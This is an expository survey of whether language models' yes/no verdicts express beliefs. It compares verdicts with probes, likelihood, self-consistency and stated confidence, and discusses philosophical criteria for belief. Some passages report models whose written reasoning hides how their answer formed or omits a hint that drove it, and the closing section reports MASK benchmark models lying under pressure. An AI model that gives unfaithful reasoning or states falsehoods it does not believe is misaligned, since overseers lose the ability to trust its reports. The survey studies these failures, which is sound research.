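Models trained to reason at length could behave differently. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning off at different points and forced the model to choose an answer, trained probes to predict its final answer, and had another model read the text so far to see whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the forced answers and probes matched the final answer long before the other model could identify it from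 the text. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, yet the written reasoning went through all four options three times.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the reasoning helped produce the answers. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions its text gave an incomplete picture of how its answer developed.

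Boppana and colleagues also looked at the points where a model reconsiders or backtracks, which could be mere habits of style. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, these reversals occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. The difference supports the view that they often reflect real uncertainty, but it is much smaller than the abstract's "almost exclusively" implies.

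A probe that reads activations in the middle of a chain of thought may only be detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than chance. But when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with thinking on, its final answer was easier to decode from its activations than the next candidate it would mention. The problem found in the puzzles therefore doesn't overturn the MMLU results from DeepSeek-R1, which forced answers also support. It applies even less to probes that read activations before the reasoning begins.

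### Comparing verdicts before and after reasoning

An observer with no access to a model's activations can ask for a direct answer, then for a reasoned one, and compare the two. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where reasoning tends to help little. Reasoning changed the answer in 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. For smaller models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the figure was 65%. These models were less certain of their answers before reasoning, so reasoning had more opportunity to change them.

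Reasoning can contribute to an answer without changing it, because the model may consider an alternative and reject it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. In the instruction-tuned models, this probability stayed mostly flat, except on hard questions. In QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, it often changed even when the answer ended up the same.

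They also added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random. In some of the models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the chain gradually raised the probability of the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the suggested answer was likely from the start, even when the chain cited the hint. Whether a chain mentions the real cause of a verdict therefore doesn't show whether the chain influenced that verdict.

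This limits what readers can learn from the chain. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested ways to predict whether a model would rationalize a hinted answer. Probes applied before any reasoning did about as well as another model that read the whole chain.

### Testing a verdict

To test whether reasoning changes a yes/no verdict, an observer should compare the model's P(True) without reasoning with its average over several reasoning chains. Single replies can mislead. If P(True) is 0.6 without reasoning and 60% of chains also end in "True", one sampled chain will contradict the most likely direct verdict 40% of the time, even though reasoning has had no overall effect. A rise in the average from 0.55 to 0.95 suggests that the reasoning contributed something. If both values are 0.95, the model probably didn't need it.

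Neither result shows whether the lean comes from knowledge or from the wording, so the observer should also ask the reverse question. Some verification prompts have no natural reverse, but many claims can be rewritten as comparisons, which can be reversed. For example, a model that answers yes when asked whether 83 × 97 is greater than 8,000 should answer no when asked whether 8,000 is greater than 83 × 97. The two questions should be asked in separate prompts, as with rival candidate answers.

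For the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini's rates of "yes" on the two questions were at most 0.01 and 0.37, so they totalled at most 0.38 instead of about 1. A total that far from 1 is evidence against a settled belief about the comparison, even if each chain of reasoning is convincing. A total near 1 rules out a strong bias towards "yes" or "no", but the model could still be consistently wrong, or undecided at 0.5 on both questions.

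When the verdicts conflict, asking for the underlying facts helps locate the problem. Gemini could state both latitudes correctly but lacked a settled standard for "south of", so defining the term in the prompt might have resolved the conflict. Claude had no date for *Puratchikkaaran*, and rewording the question could not have supplied one.

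## Does the verdict agree with the model's other signals of confidence?

An observer can learn something about what a model believes without asking it whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether James Monroe was the third US president, but hardly ever names him when asked who the third president was. Its verdict and its own answers then suggest different beliefs, which an observer would notice only by collecting both.

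Researchers commonly use four other signals.

| Signal | What it measures | What an observer needs | What it can reveal that a verdict may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the answer is as the model's reply to the question | Token probabilities | The model would rarely give the answer it affirms |
| Self-consistency | The share of sampled answers that agree | Many samples, and a way to match different wordings | The model gives rival answers about as often |
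| Verbalized confidence | The confidence the model states | Only the text of the reply | Degrees of doubt, when token probabilities are unavailable |
| Hidden-state probe | Whether the activations resemble those that accompany correct answers | Access to the activations, and labelled answers to train the probe | Information about correctness that never reaches the output |

The verdict and the model's other signals of confidence come from the same network, so a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly will probably affect all of them. If they agree, the verdict is less likely to be an artifact of the verification prompt, but it can still be false.

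### The likelihood of the answer

Programs usually measure an answer's likelihood by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities, which gives the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage. To correct for this, many researchers divide the total by the number of tokens:

total score = sum of log p(token) over the tokens of the answer

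average score = total score / number of tokens

The correction can itself mislead. Suppose the options for the third president are "Jefferson", a single token with probability 0.5, and "James Monroe", whose two tokens have probabilities 0.02 and 0.98. A softmax over the total scores gives Jefferson a confidence of 0.96, but a softmax over the average scores gives him only 0.78. "Monroe" is nearly certain once the model has written "James", so averaging offsets the unlikely first token with the likely second one.

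*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a preprint by independent researcher Aditya Ajay Phalod, compares likelihood and verdicts most directly. Each of the five small open models it tests chose the option with the highest average score, then judged that answer without reasoning first. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: average | Total | P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | Total | P(True) |
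|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for average likelihood. But average likelihood was a very weak baseline, close to guessing for all five models. The verdicts' gain over total likelihood was only 0.13, compared with 0.33 over average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, total likelihood did better than the verdicts for every model, and TinyLlama's verdicts did much worse than either likelihood measure.

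The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to answer only when it is likely to be right. If Qwen-7B had to keep its errors to 10%, it could answer 46.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions by relying on its verdicts and 33.4% by relying on the total score. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% with the verdicts and 11.8% with the total score. The total score also takes less computation, because it needs no second prompt.

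Phalod's comparison with the total score is not quite even, because it tested the total score on the options with the highest total score and the verdicts on the options with the highest average score. With Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had the higher AUROC. But when the model answered 80% of the questions, 38.7% of its answers were wrong with P(True), compared with 32.7% with the total score, probably because the total score picked more correct options to begin with. A fairer test would also have the model verify the options with the highest total score.

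The low scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and TinyLlama on ARC-Challenge should also be interpreted with caution. Both models answered about 28% of the questions correctly, which is little better than guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before answering, and this test did not allow that.

For one model, the result depended on the first sentence of the verification prompt. Phalod tried a second version that presented the task as auditing an answer. On ARC-Challenge, no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620, from below the average score (0.611) to just above it.

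Likelihood is an imperfect measure of confidence too. It depends on the answer's wording, so a correct answer in unusual words gets a low score. It also rises when the model reasons before answering, much as the probability of a verdict token does. Ye and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 about events after its training. When the model reasoned first, the average likelihood of its answers rose from 28.2% to 52.8%, while its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%.

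### Verdicts compared with a second model's surprise

A verifier can also react to another model's answer without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured the second model's perplexity, which is high when it finds the answer's tokens surprising:

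perplexity = exp(−average log p(token))

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.01, the perplexity is 100. In one example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to "1942", which flags the answer as a likely mistake.

They compared this with asking the second model "Is the proposed answer correct?" and reading the probability of "Yes". In another method, the second model answered the question itself, and they checked whether the two models' answers matched. The table gives the mean AUROC over pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first.

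| Signal from the verifier | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit verdict | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Agreement with its own answer | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that explicit verdicts are far less informative than perplexity. Their evidence for GSM8K is a separate test of eight pairs, in which the verdict had an AUROC of 0.463 and perplexity 0.663. But their full results include the same eight pairs, and the averages there are 0.625 for the verdict and 0.666 for perplexity. The choice of pairs therefore can't explain the difference between the two verdict scores, and the claim about GSM8K is unreliable.

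The gap is much larger on MMLU and TriviaQA, but the MMLU result is easy to misread because each answer was a single letter. The verifier's perplexity on that answer depends on the probability it assigns to the letter. In effect, perplexity shows whether the verifier would have chosen the same option, which is why it did about as well as comparing the two models' answers. On GSM8K, where a solution runs to many tokens, perplexity did much worse than letting the verifier solve the problem.

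The verdicts were also unusually poor. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.886 when it judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, but in the cross-model test it never exceeded 0.572 on MMLU. Part of the difference may come from the prompts and the scoring. A bare letter is harder to judge than a written answer, and Gorbett and Jana used the raw probability of "Yes" instead of its share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their results are good evidence that a verifier can have information its verdict doesn't reflect, but they don't show that as much information is lost with every verification prompt.

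### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Self-consistency can separate answers that have the same P(True). When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, so many of its verdicts had the maximum score that any cutoff low enough to accept some answers also let in at least about 24% of the wrong ones. A model that gives two answers the same P(True) may, when sampled ten times, produce one eight times and the other only once.

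Sampling also did well on TriviaQA in Gorbett and Jana's tests. Semantic entropy (the spread of meanings among sampled answers) had an AUROC of 0.804 from ten samples, compared with 0.526 for the verifier's explicit verdicts. On MMLU, semantic entropy reached only 0.611.

However, a model can repeat an answer without knowing anything about it. On Ye and colleagues' questions about events after training, the most common option made up 74.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies on average, but only 33.9% of its answers were right. On academic questions from its training data, the figures were 86.8% and 75.5%. Self-consistency was 12.3 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar material, while accuracy was 41.6 points lower. A habit such as choosing the most plausible-sounding option would produce this pattern.

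More samples don't solve the problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that DINCO, which combines self-consistency with verdicts corrected for rival answers, did better with 10 model calls than self-consistency alone did with 100. The verdicts evidently contained information that more sampling could not supply.

Verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to collect because it requires only the model's text, but it is often a poor substitute for P(True) on factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models for scores from 0 to 1, from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. All three scales performed poorly, and P(True) worked substantially better. Models tend to use only a few round numbers, as GPT-4.1 did for the mufti's term. A stated percentage also shares a weakness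 with the verdict, because the model sees the claim before rating it.

### The gap between generating and validating

If a question has one right answer, a model that expressed the same belief when generating answers as when judging them would rank the candidates in the same order both times. The probability of generating an answer need not equal its P(True). A model that assigns Jefferson a 60% chance of being correct may reasonably answer "Jefferson" every time, because that is its best guess. But if it then gives Monroe a higher P(True), its judgments conflict with its answers.

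A model's likeliest answer often differs from the one it affirms most strongly. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests of Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Picking at random from the ten candidates for each question would have produced about 100 matches, so the two measures are substantially related. The 408 mismatches probably overstate the conflict, because when several answers have a P(True) of almost exactly 1, a tiny difference decides which ranks first.

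*RankAlign* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing all the candidates instead of only the top one. It measures the correlation between the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, that a model assigns to answers when generating them and when judging them. Suppose a model generates three answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, and gives them P(True) scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20. The probabilities and scores differ a lot, but the correlation between their log-odds is about 0.98, so the model's generation and judgment are almost perfectly consistent.

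Training can narrow the gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reports that even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves between the two roles, and that fine-tuning for consistency reduced this on six tasks. The method also improved the models' performance as generators, validators or both, without using labelled data. *RankAlign* trains a model on pairs of answers so that its two rankings match more closely. This strengthened the correlation between the rankings, including on tasks outside the training data, but slightly reduced accuracy.

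Training a model to be consistent does not necessarily make it more truthful, since the model can also remove a conflict by learning to affirm its own mistakes. Such training also makes agreement less useful as evidence. If a developer has trained the verdicts to follow the likelihoods, their agreement shows little more than that the training worked.

It is also unclear whether to trust answer probability or P(True) when they disagree. Across different questions, the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, but answer probability did much better for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Gekhman and colleagues instead compared different answers to the same question, and found that P(True) ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than answer probability did in every setting they tested. These results are compatible because a score can rank the answers to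 one question well but still be a poor guide to which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

### Information that only a probe detects

A probe can test whether a model's activations contain information about correctness that none of its outputs express. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gave early evidence of this by using a probe to choose the best of 30 answers that a model had generated. Gekhman and colleagues then defined the idea formally. For a question q and a scoring method S, they measure knowledge as

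K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to q)

K resembles AUROC, except that both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so a score that reflects only the question's difficulty doesn't raise K. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

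The experiment used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and used another language model to mark the answers against a key. They added the correct answer from the key if it was not among the samples. The probe was a linear classifier that used the activations for a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer was correct.

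The probe had the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was much better than its likelihoods.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores.

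| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma affirmed "BMW Group" as strongly as "Volvo Buses", so its verdict on "Volvo Buses" alone doesn't show that it knew the answer. The likelihoods suggest that it favours BMW. Only the probe ranks both correct answers highest.

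Even so, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" below 0.5 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so using it as a verifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer. "Knowledge" here means that the activations contain enough information to rank the answers correctly, which is a weaker claim than that the model internally accepts the right one.

For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Self-consistency could not have found these answers, and a verification prompt could test them only if someone proposed them first.

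The practical gains were smaller. When the models gave their most likely next token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest likelihood raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. The probe detects more than the outputs express, but it is far from reliable. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised accuracy to 44.3%, so the probe often failed to rank an available correct answer first.

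### Does the probe learn correctness from its labels?

A probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, so it may learn what correct answers look like. Its success would then reflect the labels and not the model's knowledge. For example, a probe trained on enough questions about manufacturers could learn to favour certain kinds of company names.

Gekhman and colleagues designed their experiment with this objection in mind. They kept the test facts out of the training data, so the probe could not have memorised them. They trained it mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly, so that it would learn to detect a distinction the model already made. They also compared answers to the same question. A probe that only detected uncertainty might mark a wrong answer as doubtful, but this would not be enough to rank a correct answer above all the wrong ones.

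These precautions deal well with memorised facts but less well with subtler cues. The correct answers in the training data were the model's first choices, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, so a probe could learn which answers the model was likely to give. That can't explain the cases where the probe ranked first a correct answer the model never produced, but it could have affected the other results.

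The comparison with verdicts is also uneven, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions and P(True) involved no training. Part of the 40% gap may come from this training, and a verifier trained on the same labels might close some of it. But training a verifier, unlike training a probe, changes the model and therefore its verdicts.

Ye and colleagues' results provide a different check on whether a probe relies only on the general appearance of correct answers. Such a probe should work about as well on facts the model had never encountered, but theirs did worse on them. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a linear probe's score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 80.2% on academic questions and 83.3% on web questions from the training data, but 60.9% and 64.3% on the two sets of later events. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores on later events were about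 51%, roughly chance. Some of the estimates are unstable, since adding five worked examples to the prompt raised one of those scores from 51% to 70%. But the probe did better on material from the training data with every model and prompt they tested, which suggests that it reads something the model learned.

Ye and colleagues' headline comparison is less convincing. On facts about subjects that appeared only once in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% of questions correctly, while the probe scored 84.3%. They interpret the difference as knowledge that the model fails to express. But the two figures measure different things, and they themselves warn against comparing absolute values across measures. A probe can detect that an answer is wrong even if the model has not learned the right one.

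The model's verdicts on those rare facts are a closer comparison with the probes, since both concern whether an answer is correct. Only 43.2% of the verdicts were right. A strong tendency to say "incorrect" would produce a low figure like this even if P(True) ranked the answers well, and this model did reject most of its correct answers. Some of the gap between verdicts and probes may therefore come from how high P(True) must be before the model says "correct".

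### Why a model can miss an error in a sum

A model's verdict can fail to reflect information in its activations because the network computes that information too late. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short solutions to problems such as adding 5 apples and 8 apples, then completed a sentence that called the solution valid or invalid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum ("5 + 8 = 16"). Others had the right sum but a wrong conclusion ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples.").

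The researchers gave each model pairs of solutions, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both solutions correctly. When the error was in the sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.5% of the pairs right, Llama 3.2 3B got 87.7%, Phi-3 Mini got 89.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 99.0%.

To find out how the models did this, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a form of activation patching. The basic method runs a model on a solution with an error and stores its activations. It then runs the model on the correct solution, replacing one component's activations with the stored ones. If the verdict moves from "valid" towards "invalid", that component helps to detect the error. Testing every component this way takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used a faster approximation. For each type of problem, fewer than 0.1% of the network's connections were enough to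 reproduce the model's behaviour.

The most important components were attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads because they check whether the numbers in the solution match. The researchers could control the verdict by changing the activations of a few of these heads. Comparing the numbers catches the error in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", since 13 and 16 differ. But it misses the error if the solution says that 5 + 8 is 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, because the numbers match. The high detection rates come from solutions that contradict themselves, so they don't show that the models checked the addition.

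The models could do the addition, but mostly in their higher layers. A network processes its layers in order, so the check, which took place in the middle layers, happened before the models had fully worked out the sum. To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to lower ones. The models then became much better at detecting errors, which is strong evidence that they had been computing the sum too late for the check to use it.

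The study tested only small models on sums of single-digit numbers, and the models gave verdicts without reasoning, so larger models may check arithmetic differently. The mechanism would still help explain why writing out the working improves verification, since even the early layers can compare a written "5 + 8 = 13" with the 16 in the solution.

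## When does a verdict count as a belief?

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia may take the answer to be true, but the "yes" has at least four other possible explanations.

| Other explanation of the "yes" | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model predicts what people accept as true | It affirms popular misconceptions, even those it avoids when a task depends on the facts |
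| It predicts what a grader would mark correct | Its verdict on Canberra changes to "no" when the prompt mentions an answer key that lists Sydney because of a typing error |
| It goes along with the prompt | In separate prompts, it also says "yes" to Sydney and Melbourne |
| It reaches a new conclusion while reasoning | Without reasoning, it says "no" or has a P(True) near 0.5 |

The first of these explanations is the hardest to rule out. Questions about popular misconceptions can distinguish the truth from what most people think, but no answer key can distinguish it from what well-informed people accept, because its writers rely on well-informed sources too.

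A conclusion the model reaches while reasoning may still be a belief. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper comes to believe the product is 8,051. The person can remember the result, but a model normally starts its next conversation without it. If belief requires a stable disposition, as in the provisional definition, the conclusion counts as a belief only if the model would reach it again in nearly every chain of thought on the same question.

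### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They focus on internal representations because they doubt that a model's behaviour alone reveals stable beliefs. Economists can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. The criteria can still guide the interpretation of verdicts, even though verdicts are behaviour.

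**Accuracy** means that the model is mostly right about things it should know. Beliefs help explain a model's success at its tasks only if many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is usually right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but the speaker can still have many false beliefs about other things.

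A verdict can be accurate without being a belief, because other properties can coincide with truth on the questions researchers use. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "true and believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, they re-examined probes that had classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned a property that matched truth only in affirmative sentences.

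**Coherence** means that a model gives the same verdict on different wordings of a claim, rejects the claim's negation if it accepts the claim, and judges combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" consistently with their parts. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, since what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as the truth.

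**Uniformity** means that one method of reading beliefs works across subjects. A verification prompt would fail this criterion if a P(True) of 0.8 indicated acceptance of claims about cities but doubt about claims in chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers would then struggle to find out what it believed about a new subject.

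**Use** means that the model relies on the representation when it produces other outputs. In one example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers alter its activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then chooses the newspaper, the original representation was guiding its choice. A verdict alone can't satisfy this criterion, because it is only one output.

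Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. An overly strict requirement would count against a model that changes its verdict for a good reason, such as new evidence in the conversation.

### Does a text predictor aim at the truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that belief also has a standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, the function of internal states is to help it predict well. If a false representation does this, it is not a mistake and therefore not a belief, even if it is part of a detailed model of the world.

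On this view, a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, but further training that rewards truthful answers can give it some. So even the well-calibrated verdicts that Kadavath and colleagues obtained from purely pretrained models would not have expressed beliefs.

It is unclear how well additional training solves the problem. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they think is true. Training on these ratings may therefore teach the model to predict what people accept.

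Sceptics reject talk of belief more broadly. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. On this view, "the model believes that Canberra is the capital" is at best shorthand for how the model behaves. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced humans who track the truth at least some of the time, and training a model to predict text could have a similar side effect.

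Hofweber and colleagues could accept this reply without giving up their position. They allow that a model may represent the world accurately because this helps it predict text, but deny that accuracy alone makes the representation a belief. They would then need to explain why truth is the standard for representations in human brains, which evolved because they helped people reproduce, but not for those in pretrained networks.

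The other reply to the sceptics is that belief requires only a stable state that guides action. Smolin and Wilder avoid the dispute by asking only whether attributing beliefs helps predict a model's outputs. They find that it can, and note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model has beliefs. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about when they interpret a verdict. Even as shorthand, saying that the model believes an answer is useful only if it helps predict what the model will do elsewhere.

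### Strength of belief and coherence

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a claim p. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the probability of all affirmative replies, such as "yes" and "indeed", by the total probability of all affirmative and negative replies. If only "yes" and "no" are counted, this is P(True). The definition therefore gives a philosophical interpretation of a quantity researchers were already using, if the model has beliefs at all.

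One argument that credences should be coherent comes from the philosopher James Joyce. A model might have a credence of 0.8 that an answer is correct and 0.6 that it is wrong. Lowering each by 0.2 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. This lowers the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.32 if the answer is correct, and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it is wrong.

| Credences (correct, wrong) | Error if the answer is correct | Error if it is wrong |
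|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair of credences has a smaller error whether the claim is true or false. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with this advantage, so a believer that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent. Averaging over a plain and a negated question also replaces an incoherent pair with a coherent one.

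People's beliefs are often incoherent, so an incoherent pair of verdicts doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues add that a model can learn contradictions from its training text. Such a model predicts that text well but is incoherent, and its verdicts don't show whether it is irrational or only reproducing its data. Telling these apart would require training a model on text with a known amount of contradiction, which some of the same researchers have begun to do.

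### Does a model use its confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer or decline a question. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models answered without reasoning first.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling. In a separate verification prompt, they showed the model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

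In the second phase, the models could decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase, when it didn't have this option, predicted which questions it declined. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. The question's difficulty, its subject matter and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia were much weaker predictors.

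The graded verdicts also predicted when each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. This is good evidence that a verdict can reflect something the model uses elsewhere, since the decision came in a different prompt with no mention of the verdict.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. They then added this difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions, or subtracted it. Gemma declined 28.2% of these questions without the intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence.

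The researchers attribute 67.1% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because the measure of confidence is almost a measure of the decision itself. They measured the change in confidence as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the probability of declining. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it declined whenever the probability of declining exceeded the best answer's.

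The choice of the 50 questions raises a similar problem. "High confidence" meant a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of declining, so the added activations may partly represent a tendency to decline. Activations from the first phase, which had no option to decline, would have given a cleaner test.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase still predicted its decisions, but the model was too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it declined about half the time, although the instructions required an answer. The researchers also prompted the model to estimate how likely an all-knowing "oracle" was to judge its answer correct. Such an oracle marks an answer correct only if it is true, so the experiment can't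 distinguish the model's belief about the answer from its prediction about a grader.

Together, the results are reasonable evidence that models act on their confidence, but weaker evidence that this confidence is accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when it declined more than half the questions. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both measures of confidence fairly well, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model can evidently act on a state that is a poor guide to the truth, as people do when they act on a false belief.

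### Neutral answers and statements under pressure

A belief should also stay the same when the model has a reason to state something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models with 1,500 prompts that pressured them to make false statements. Some prompts gave the model a role in which the truth would be inconvenient.

For each fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, they also asked the model a neutral question three times. If the fact had only two possible values, they added two indirect questions. When the neutral answers were consistent, they recorded the shared answer as the model's belief. Otherwise, they recorded "no belief". Another model determined what each reply claimed. A reply under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the belief, whether or not the belief was true.

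Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. Larger models also gave consistent answers to neutral prompts more often, which fits the idea that their beliefs are more stable.

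A verdict is weak evidence of belief if the prompt gives the model a reason to prefer one answer. If a prompt casts the model as a company's press officer and asks whether a damaging report is correct, the model may answer "no" only because the role calls for it. Ren and colleagues took care not to include false evidence in their pressure prompts, because it might have changed the model's belief as well as its answer.

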